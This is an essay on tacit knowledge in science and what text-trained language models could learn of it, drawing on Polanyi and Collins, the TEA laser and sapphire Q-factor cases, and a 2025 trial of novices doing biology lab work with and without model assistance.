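# Tacit Knowledge in Science and What a Text-Trained Model Could Learn of It

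## What tacit knowledge is and what a text-trained model learns from

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words or symbols. Scientists depend on it to get an apparatus to work, recognize a good image, and decide which results to believe and which papers to skip. Much of this knowledge never appears in their publications. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text. How much of a scientist's tacit knowledge they could learn depends on why it was not written down, and the reasons vary considerably.

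Takashi Taniguchi, of the National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) in Tsukuba, Japan, grows crystals of hexagonal boron nitride. Physicists place graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on slivers of the crystal because it is flat and pure enough not to disturb graphene's electrons. When Scientific American's *The Crystal Kings* profiled Taniguchi and his colleague Kenji Watanabe in August 2019, they had agreements to supply more than 210 institutions. Andre Geim, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on graphene, had tried four or five other sources and called them all rubbish. A group at Kansas State University had come close with a cheaper furnace method, but its crystals had ten times as many defects. In 2021, NIMS's *The Go-To Guy for Ultra-Pure hBN Crystals* still described Taniguchi's crystals as the highest quality available.

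The outline of the process is public. A hydraulic press seven metres tall squeezes a capsule of boron nitride and barium compounds for days, at more than 1,500 °C and up to 40,000 times atmospheric pressure. One thing rivals lack is the press itself. But Taniguchi would not give the exact recipe for the barium layer, which he liked to vary from batch to batch, and he could not have explained everything even if he had wanted to, because nobody knows how to measure what happens inside the capsule while the crystal forms. He ran the press alone, and in 2019 he had not chosen a protégé.

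### Polanyi's claim

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this sort of knowledge its name and its slogan. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples are ordinary ones. People pick out a familiar face among a million and usually cannot say how. A cyclist stays upright with no idea, or a quite mistaken idea, of what she is doing to stay upright. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, even supplied the rule she obeys. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, she must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius r such that

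r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist going twice as fast at the same lean must steer a curve four times as wide, and one leaning twice as far at the same speed must steer a curve half as wide. Memorizing this rule does not help a beginner ride.

Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A skilled person relies on some things in order to attend to others, as a cyclist relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride. She may be unable to identify the things she relies on, and attending to them directly tends to wreck the performance, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and seizes up. Polanyi thought scientific judgment had the same structure. He argued that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for an inquiry, and that no firm rules settle when a proposed solution has been verified or refuted. If he was right, the tacit part of science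 extends well beyond manual skill.

Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that teachers can pass on skills they cannot fully put into words. Their instructions leave a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not have told him. Polanyi supported this with an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon learned to distinguish these syllables from the others, showing signs of expecting the shock at the right ones, but when questioned they could not identify which ones those were.

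### Collins's three kinds

The phrase "cannot tell" is vague. It could mean that the knower cannot tell at some particular time or cannot tell ever, a question raised in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical study of the later literature. The British sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject in the early 1970s by watching scientists learn to build a new kind of laser, set out to remove this vagueness in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that the subject began to make sense only when he realised he had to work out what explicit knowledge was before he could classify the tacit.

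Collins starts his account of explicit knowledge with strings, which are physical things with a pattern in them, such as ink on paper or sound waves in air. Strings have no meaning until somebody interprets them. Knowledge becomes explicit when strings can convey it. Sometimes a longer string works where a short one failed (Collins calls this elaboration), and sometimes the string has to change its form (transformation). People can also make knowledge explicit by building a machine that carries out the task or by finding a scientific explanation of it. Collins used these four senses of "explicit" to sort tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit.

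Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone is keeping it secret, writing it out takes too much work, or the knower does not realise what the other person lacks, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a family recipe may not mention that the butter should be cold, because in that kitchen it always was. Anyone who asks the right question can learn the missing detail. Collins therefore concludes that relational knowledge can be stated, a bit at a time. But some of it always remains unwritten because, as Collins and Thorne (2026) stress in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, scientists invent new practices while they write up old ones.

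Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the trained body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. A string exists in this case, namely Polanyi's formula. Human beings just cannot compute with it fast enough to stay up. A robot with quicker reactions might, and so Collins holds that somatic knowledge can in principle be explicated and mechanised, however people themselves go on acquiring it. (*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success concerns the task of cycling and leaves the cyclist's own knowledge exactly as tacit as before.)

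On Collins's account, collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one member of it. His standard example is the social rules of language, such as which greeting suits a funeral, when an insult is affectionate, and which phrase went stale last year. No one has a full list of these rules, and any list would go out of date. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a person's fluency to a thermometer reading, which depends on the liquid the thermometer is in. People get this knowledge by taking part in the life of that society, and he thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some genius may one day explain the social scientifically, but not by small steps from what anyone knows now. Other philosophers dispute whether collective tacit knowledge deserves this special status.

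The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner, who acquires each by spending time with someone who has it. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Taniguchi's barium recipe is relational knowledge. His skill with the knife and wrench when freeing the capsule from its metal casing is presumably somatic in part. Nobody knows what happens to the boron nitride under pressure, so that is not tacit knowledge.

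### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, the developers feed in a passage from a very large collection of books, articles and web pages and compare the model's prediction with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

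Collins likens a text-trained model to predictive text on a phone, which completes "what is the highest mountain in t" with "he world" because writers so often do. The comparison describes the training task fairly but understates what the task can teach. Most passages of any length are new, so a model can't predict them well from stored phrases alone. A model that predicts the next line of an unfamiliar laboratory protocol or referee's report well must have learned something about how chemists and referees work, though nobody gave it rules of chemistry or refereeing to follow during this training.

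Developers then train the model further on feedback. For ChatGPT, people wrote demonstrations of good answers and ranked alternative answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and the developers adjusted the language model until its answers scored well. Developers also reward answers that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. Ranking may convey tacit knowledge, because the people who rank need not be able to say why one answer is better. Collins describes this further training as socialising the model after the fact, by hand.

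A model can also use material that was not in its training data. A user may put a protocol, lab notes or several hundred worked cases into the input, or a search system may fetch them. The model's parameters don't change, and it can draw on the documents only while they are in the input. Many models now also take in images and sound, and many operate tools, including web browsers and programs they write and run themselves. Below, "text-trained model" means a model whose knowledge comes mainly from written text. The leading systems of 2026 are already more than that, so a limit on what text can convey is not automatically a limit on them.

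### Stating a rule and learning from examples

Expert systems, an earlier form of artificial intelligence, were limited by the problem Polanyi described. In the 1980s and 1990s, their builders interviewed specialists and coded what they heard as if-then rules. The programs left out whatever the specialists could not put into words, and, as Collins notes, the rules they did contain stayed the same while the world changed.

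Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove from this history that no set of human-readable rules could capture everything a language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. The proof fails because the expert systems of the 1980s contained only the rules that people had managed to extract and code, so their weakness doesn't show what a much longer or better set could do. But Cheng is right that builders of expert systems needed the expert to state the skill, whereas builders of language models need only a record of people exercising it.

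A skill that cannot be stated as a rule may still be learnable from many written examples of its use, and most of the later cases depend on this distinction. Polanyi's arguments are about what can be told, and examples can teach a skill without stating its rule. The subjects of Lazarus and McCleary, for instance, learned from cases what they could not say. English is the clearest illustration, since language models write it fluently although no grammarian has written down all the rules of good English. Collins accepts this and attributes it to the fluency of nearly everyone whose writing goes into the training text. On matters of substance, he says, the internet has no such uniformity and contains every possible opinion.

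*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct experimental evidence from a modest setting, written exchanges between mathematics tutors and young pupils that each end in a pupil's mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step procedure for responding, which represents what experts can say about their own skill. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then had the model reply to 122 new mistakes using different guidance, and scored the replies from 0 to 10. Replies that followed the guidance drawn from examples scored 0.25 points higher than replies that followed the experts' procedure. Guidance the model wrote without seeing any exchanges did no better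 than the experts' procedure, so the gain came from the examples rather than from what the model already knew about teaching.

The guidance also helped people. Novices with no guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts' replies. The shortfall was 0.43 with the experts' procedure, and there was none with the guidance from examples. However, GPT-4o itself did the main scoring, with human tutors rating 40 replies as a check, and nearly all of the novices' gain over the experts' procedure was in how caring the replies were, not in how useful. Acknowledging the pupil's effort was an explicit instruction in the model's guidance, whereas encouragement was one option among many in the experts' procedure. The model's replies also outscored the experts' own, which suggests that the scale rewards visible warmth. Still, by reading 320 cases, the model found something in the experts' replies that interviews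 with four experts had not brought out.

Tutoring by text message is an easy case, though, because all the tutor's information and responses were already in writing. Written examples can teach a skill only if using it leaves a written record that includes the features the expert responds to. A log of Taniguchi's press might include temperatures, pressures and times. If he also goes by how a half-cleaned capsule looks, a model could not learn that from the log, however many batches it covered.

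Collins and Thorne raise a version of this worry about science in general. They argue that the judgments that matter at the frontier form in conversation within small closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to these conversations. A related paper from the same programme, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the failures of these systems into thirteen kinds and traces them to one main cause, the sources of their information. This complaint differs from Polanyi's because it concerns which examples get into the record, and recording seminars would partly address it. Collins and Thorne accept that recordings could help but doubt they would be enough, since scientists also serve a long general apprenticeship before they join any such group, and overheard talk would not replace it.

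### Five routes and three questions

It helps to separate the ways in which knowledge can pass from one person to another, or from people to a model.

- Being told: someone states the missing fact, aloud or in print. A model gets whatever people have written down, plus whatever a user supplies at the time.
- Inferring from many texts: the learner works out a pattern that no single text contains. This is the main business of a language model, and no human being can read on the same scale.
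- Being shown: the learner watches the work or looks at the specimen. Text offers only descriptions. Models that take images or video have some of this route.
- Doing: the learner tries, fails and adjusts. Taniguchi was preparing batch number 943 when his visitor called in 2019. A model can practise where the task runs on a computer, and elsewhere it needs instruments or a robot.
- Belonging: the learner lives among the people who have the knowledge, and they correct him until he judges as they do. Collins holds that collective knowledge passes in no other way, and that a language model, "born into a body of text", has not had this upbringing.

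In practice, people learn both by doing and by being told. Taniguchi learns from making batches of crystals, but his long-standing users also tell him how each variation in the recipe turned out. By measuring how freely electrons move in their graphene, they can detect impurities that his own laboratory cannot. This community took years to form around his crystals.

Each case below raises the same three questions. Could the knowledge be written down? Is it written somewhere a model might learn from? Is there a part of it that text cannot convey, even with unlimited examples? For the boron nitride crystals, the barium recipe could be written down, but as of 2019 the crystals' maker was withholding it. It is harder to say whether a stranger with the full recipe and an identical press would grow crystals as good as his, and the only way to find out would be to have someone try.

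## Building a laser and measuring a sapphire crystal from published papers

Around 1971, physicists in several British laboratories set out to build a new laser from Canada that they had read about. They had the money and the general skill to make one. Harry Collins, then a sociology student, visited the laboratories to see how they were getting on.

The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric discharge excites the gas, which then amplifies infrared light as it bounces between two mirrors. In the late 1960s many groups were trying to get more power by raising the gas pressure. But above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr) a discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a thin channel that leaves most of the gas unexcited. Physicists at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin",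 sent the current across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and made the pulse so short that it ended before an arc could form. Their laser first worked early in 1968 but stayed secret for two years. Most British scientists learned of it from a short item in New Scientist in January 1970.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, identified seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He asked at each for the names of the others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the first ones on the laser. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique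 had reached Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. About thirteen papers a quarter were citing the first Canadian article, so there was plenty to read. Every laboratory that succeeded, apart from Origin, had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. A single visit often wasn't enough, and builders who failed after returning home would telephone and visit again.

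Every laboratory that passed on the skill had itself built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. A text-trained model is also an intermediary that has never built a laser. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are the part of the study most relevant to such models.

### The lead from the capacitor

In at least one case, the readers lacked something quite simple, which Collins explained most plainly in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A TEA laser gets its pulse from a capacitor, which stores charge at high voltage and then releases it into the gas. The capacitor was heavy and about as big as a car battery, so a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. He then used a long lead to connect it to the laser's top electrode, which was some way above.

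The long lead stopped the laser from working. A changing current in a wire creates a magnetic field that opposes the change. Physicists call this property inductance, and a longer wire has more of it. If the lead has inductance L and the capacitor has capacitance C, the current takes a time of roughly

t ≈ (π/2)√(LC)

to reach its peak. A metre of ordinary wire has an inductance of about one microhenry. To take an illustrative capacitor of 0.02 microfarads, a metre of lead gives a rise time of about 0.22 microseconds and ten centimetres gives about 0.07. The peak current with the long lead is also only about a third as large. A slow, weak pulse gives the discharge time to collapse into an arc, and the laser doesn't lase.

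A circuit diagram shows a lead as a line whose length means nothing, so a builder could follow a correct diagram faithfully and still fail because the leads were too long. People who had spent time around a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the top electrode, because the people they had visited did it that way. This kept their leads short, and their lasers worked. Collins and Thorne suspect that whoever first mounted the capacitor this way was thinking of inductance, but those who copied the arrangement did not need to know the reason for it, which became common knowledge only later.

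Physics textbooks in 1970 covered inductance, but the builders who failed didn't know that it mattered here. One laser builder told Collins that the crucial part lay in the electrical characteristics of the mechanical structures, and compared it to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. If he was right, radar engineers already had much of the relevant experience, and a model that had read their literature as well as the laser papers might have suspected the lead. This is a guess, but someone could test it by training a model only on text from before 1971, describing the circuit and the bench to it, and asking why the laser fails.

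Written information also misled people by being too exact. A later version of the laser needed electrodes with a particular curve, the Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory spent perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to make the electrodes and found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. A model trained on the equations would presumably have passed on the same false impression of how much precision was needed.

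Some of the trouble came from secrecy and ignorance rather than tacit knowledge. Several builders answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. The source laboratories also did not fully understand their own machines. One builder had four theories of how his laser worked, all contradicting one another. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work, and gave up.

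Collins admitted that he had chosen a case that suited his argument, a new device that physicists had learned little about in their training. The papers were also poor instructions, because the early authors mostly wanted to establish that they were first. A member of Origin told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The finding therefore applies to papers as laser physicists wrote them around 1970, and a fuller text might have done better. By the time Collins published, somebody had written one, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university group was still building a laser from it when Collins wrote. They had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite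 instead of aluminium.

### Twenty years of trying to hear sapphire ring

In the second case the written instructions were better, but the failure lasted much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating. They wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, where the mirrors' own vibrations can hide the signal. The longer a crystal rings, the purer its tone, and the less its vibration spills into the frequencies of the waves.

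Physicists express the ringing as a quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. To measure it they drive the crystal at one of its natural frequencies, switch off the drive, and record the ring-down, the dying away of the vibration. If the frequency is f and the amplitude falls to 1/e of its starting value (about 37%) in a time τ, then

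Q = π f τ

Q is 2π divided by the fraction of its energy that the crystal loses in one cycle. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so in one cycle, which lasts 1/f, the crystal loses a fraction 2/(fτ) of its energy, and Q is therefore π f τ. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs in sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸. For a crystal ringing at 40,000 cycles a second, τ is then 4 × 10⁸ / (π × 40,000), or about 3,200 seconds (53 minutes). Collins wrote that ring-down times can run to tens of years, which must be a mistake. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the result, but for about twenty years after the Moscow measurements, nobody outside that university got above about 5 × 10⁷, which at the same frequency means a ring-down of under seven minutes.

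The crystal is a cylinder a few centimetres across, hung in a vacuum chamber by a loop of thread or wire around its middle. A clamp above holds the ends of the loop, and a laser tracks the movement of one end face. The measurement is difficult because the crystal can lose energy to its surroundings, including the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and any such loss makes the sapphire look worse than it is.

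In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions but never got a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. He came back with another in June 1999. The team spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week and then measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. American-grown sapphire gave a similar figure, which ruled out the suspicion that the Russians had special crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors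 of Test Mass Materials*, a Glasgow doctoral thesis (Sneddon, 2001), gives 2.59 × 10⁸ for one sample.

The leader of the Glasgow group thought that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to do several runs in a morning, get the same Q each time and conclude that this was the Q of the crystal. Checkhov would go on for days, changing things by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. He also halved the two and a half hours that the group had been spending on pumping air out of the chamber before every measurement. He kept the best vacuum for the final runs, since a poorer one was good enough for finding out what worked.

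He also hung the crystal on a very short thread. A thread has natural frequencies, and if one of them lies near the crystal's frequency, the thread drains energy from the crystal. A shorter thread has frequencies that are further apart, which makes them easier to avoid. The Glasgow group had been using suspensions about as long as those planned for the detectors.

The thread changed from steel piano wire to fine Chinese silk, which Checkhov supplied, and the grease changed from a commercial laboratory product to lard. In one method, Checkhov greased a thicker thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal from it, which left a faint ring of fat. He then rehung the crystal on the fine silk in that ring. In the other method, he greased the silk by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists found that only some people's skin grease worked, and their notebooks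 came to include entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

Some of this was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues stated that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and gave pork fat as the example. The book also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic and attach no meaning to the length of the thread. The Glasgow group could have read that grease matters and still not have known that it mattered enough to spend days on. A model trained on the book would also have had the sentence about pork fat, but no more reason than the group had to single it out.

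It is hard to say how much the visits helped by passing on knowledge, because Checkhov also brought thread, a better crystal and a week of undivided effort. Visits may not have been the only way to get the Russian results, since Collins briefly mentions that an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced them independently with tungsten wire.

### Trust

Before the visits, some Western physicists doubted the Moscow figure. They did not know how to rank a Russian laboratory, and the Russians had let people think their crystals might come from military work. But there was a good argument for believing the figure. A careless experimenter gets a Q that is too low, because a crystal can lose energy in many ways and has hardly any way to gain it by accident. A single high reading therefore deserved more weight than several low ones. Anyone could have worked this out from the physics,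 including a text-trained model.

Within days of arriving in Moscow, the Glasgow group became convinced that the Moscow result was real, before they had seen a high Q anywhere. They stayed convinced through months of failure and the episode of the mislabelled crystal. Collins argues that this trust came before the replication, since people persist only with something they believe can be done. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers told him that these too took enormous patience to start, and added, "Once you know it will go you can do it." If the Glasgow group had thought the Moscow result was a mistake, they would have stopped.

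The group's leader based his trust partly on a sense of knowing at once that a person was reliable, which would be hard to put in a text. He also recalled that Checkhov would warn them that a certain change would make things worse, and when they made it, things got worse. Correct predictions are ordinary evidence, and a log of them could have persuaded someone who had never met Checkhov. We cannot learn from this case how often such personal trust misleads, because here it turned out to be justified.

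### Five reasons why knowledge goes untold

Nine years before he settled on the three kinds of tacit knowledge, Collins listed what a scientist can learn by visiting a laboratory but not by reading a paper.

- Concealed knowledge. People keep their tricks to themselves, or a journal has no room for them. The laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing are an instance of the first, and the vacuum Checkhov used for trial runs is an instance of the second.
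- Mismatched salience. This is the trouble with the family recipe that leaves out the cold butter. A difficult experiment has endless variables, and expert and learner attend to different ones. The short thread is an example.
- Ostensive knowledge. Words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey something that a person can show by pointing or by letting someone feel it. A Glasgow physicist judged the grease by the look of the band it left on the crystal, and could not state the right amount.
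- Unrecognised knowledge. The expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit. Builders who copied the inverted capacitor learned this way. In the working-paper version, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), the example is Stradivarius's varnish, whose importance for his violins people had only just recognised.
- Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge. People do some things without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins found none of this passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the same broad language of science.

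People can write down concealed, mismatched and unrecognised knowledge once they notice it and are willing to. Ostensive knowledge is harder to put into text. Collins is right that there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, or for how far to polish a tungsten wire, but that may be only because nobody has needed one. A physicist could weigh the thread before and after greasing it, but has little reason to, because trying again takes less work than measuring the grease.

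Collins proposed that experimenters also report how hard the measurement was. In his model paragraph, they say that their first result took 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs, with a range of one to thirteen. A stranger would then know how long to persevere, which is a large part of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov. Authors leave this out because it looks like weakness. A student who learns from papers in which everything seems to have worked is a bad judge of when to give up, and a model that has read thousands of them presumably would be too.

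Something close to his proposal appeared a few years later. Heinert, Zimmer and colleagues (2007), in *High-sensitivity tool for studying phonon related mechanical losses in low loss materials*, describe a similar apparatus in Jena and warn that the real measurements can begin only after about thirty runs, with the crystal turned a little each time. They also give figures for other matters of skill. The wire should be thin enough that the crystal's weight stresses it to more than half its breaking point, and tilting the crystal by a few arc minutes may lower the Q. A later paper, *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator* (2015), shows how laborious the work is, since each data point on wire length required an entirely new suspension.

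### From speech to print

Collins and Thorne fit such cases into a general account of how scientific knowledge matures. It begins in closed conversations among experts, which they say language models cannot join. They count emails as speech when the people writing them already know each other in person. The experts argue, drop most new ideas and refine the rest. Some of what survives goes into informal notes, then preprints, then journals, and by the time it reaches textbooks, experts may have little left to argue about. Some of the tacit knowledge becomes explicit along the way, but never all of it, because new work keeps adding more tacit knowledge.

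On this account, language models pick up knowledge only as it reaches print. When the first papers appear, the written record is sparse and contradictory, and a model's answers are unreliable. The answers become sound as specialists agree and write more. Collins and Thorne add a last stage, in which the settled text dominates so heavily that a model misses a small change to a problem, even when the change makes the usual answer wrong. The section on physics problems describes the puzzles they used to test this.

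The TEA laser went through these stages in about fifty years. A model trained in 1971 could have learned the textbook theory of inductance and read a few uninformative letters to journals. A few years later it could have read the article with the scale drawings. It could also have read *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (1976) by Maggs, a British laser builder who had set out to bring together all the knowledge and experience of TEA laser design that existed in 1974. By 2020 the secret of the short lead had reached hobbyists. Hackaday's *No doorknobs needed for this nitrogen laser build* (2020) describes how an amateur, Les Wright, chose capacitors for a home-made nitrogen TEA laser and explains that they need very low inductance. A model trained on today's web could warn a beginner to keep the lead short, a warning the British builders never received.

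The sapphire technique spread faster. In 2002 the Moscow physicists presented their suspension method to the American gravitational-wave project LIGO in a set of slides, *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire* (Braginsky and Mitrofanov 2002), which list the materials for the loop, the best length relative to the wire's own resonances, and the layer of grease. A year later two Caltech physicists, Willems and Busby (2003), in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, reported hanging two 40-kilogram sapphires from steel wires they had "polished and greased with lard", and measured Qs of 200 million or more in both. Glasgow had switched from steel to silk on Checkhov's advice, so the silk may have mattered less than the grease, though the comparison is loose because Caltech's crystals were much bigger. Learners who copy an expert also copy his useless habits,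 and people find out which habits matter by varying them and writing down the results.

Few of these documents exist, and a model may learn little from a text that occurs once in its training data. But a search system can fetch even a single laboratory note, so rarity is less of an obstacle at the second stage than Collins and Thorne suggest, if the note exists and the model or its user knows to look for it.

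### A permanent gap or a delay

Collins and Thorne conclude that models will always be behind because the supply of unwritten knowledge never runs out. The premise seems right, but the conclusion depends on whether one means a particular piece of that knowledge or all of it.

Their account describes a delay before any particular piece of knowledge is written down, as happened with the short lead. Their argument doesn't identify any knowledge that has to stay in speech, and it couldn't, because they are discussing relational knowledge, which can by definition be stated.

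For the whole stock there is a gap at every moment, and its size depends on the delay. The theory of queues has a simple result for this, Little's law. In a steady state, the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits:

N = λW

Suppose the scientists in some field come up with 100 unwritten tricks a year and each takes five years to reach print. About 500 are then unwritten at any time. If the wait falls to a month, the number is about eight. It never reaches zero, so Collins and Thorne are right that the gap is permanent, but eight missing tricks are a much smaller obstacle than 500. The long wait, which they treat as a fixture of science, is partly a result of what laboratories choose to record and share. A group would shorten it a great deal by recording its conversations, keeping notes on failed runs as well as successful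 ones, and giving a model access to these records.

Collins and Thorne reply that specialist groups keep out most nonsense by controlling who takes part in their conversations. Models that learned from speech of every kind would take in the nonsense too, and they think this would be impossible to correct afterwards. That is a good reason not to train a model on everything people say, but it is a weaker objection to a laboratory giving a model its own recordings, because the group has already chosen who took part in them.

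Applying Little's law also assumes that every trick eventually gets written down, and many surely don't. Fred-grease is in print because a sociologist happened to be in Glasgow that summer. We can't count the tricks that died with the people who knew them, so two cases that ended well may lead us to overestimate how much eventually gets written down.

The backlog affects people as well as machines. A British physicist who had only the journals in 1971 lacked the same fact about the lead that a model would lack, but he could telephone Origin or fly there. A model can ask its user questions, and it could work through a tedious list that a person might be embarrassed to ask (how long is the lead, what is the thread, how many runs have you done). That would help with mismatched salience, but it would help with unrecognised knowledge only if the list happened to include the right item.

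None of these later documents specifies the amount of grease. The Caltech note mentions lard but gives no quantity, and the Jena group describe polishing their tungsten wire with diamond paste and cleaning it, but do not mention grease. People seem to have managed without the figure because they can see from the result when they have got it wrong. A thread with too little grease gives a low Q the same day, just as a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. For measurements of this kind, a written instruction to vary the grease, with an honest estimate of how many attempts to expect, may teach most of what people would learn by watching Checkhov.

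## Novices learning laboratory skills with and without a language model

The physicists who struggled with lasers and sapphire were already skilled experimenters, and they could telephone or visit someone who had succeeded. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site, in Massachusetts, put 153 beginners in a well-equipped biology laboratory with no teacher. All of them had the internet, and half also had the strongest language models then available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

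The participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They blocked email and messaging so that nobody could consult an expert. Each task came with an objective but no protocol, and participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model. Active Site wanted to find out whether models could give untrained people skills that might be misused, and it chose low-risk materials.

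Hong and colleagues counted three of the five basic tasks as the core sequence: keeping cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and a third task open only to people who had succeeded with the cells. Their main question was how many people would complete all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues' paper gives the ratios.

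| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

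Slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with models than without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What nine successes can tell us

A risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, and five of the 76 without, so

RR = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Taken at face value, 0.79 means that models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the ratio would have been 1.18 if two more model users had finished.

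A standard approximation shows why the result is so fragile. If a people succeed out of n₁ in one group and b out of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

s ≈ √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The 95% interval then runs from RR/k to RR × k, where k = e^(1.96s). When success is rare, the terms 1/a and 1/b are much larger than the others, so the precision depends mainly on how many people succeed and only slightly on how many take part. With four and five successes, k is about 3.6. With 53 and 42, as in cell culture, it is about 1.3. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, and their intervals, shown in the table, are similar. By their figures, models might have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters to more than doubling it.

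The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would finish without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell-culture result rests on many more successes. Its P value of 0.059 means that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Hong and colleagues also tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the evidence is a little weaker than it appears. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of model users succeeded against 63% of the others, a wider gap that did pass the threshold. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

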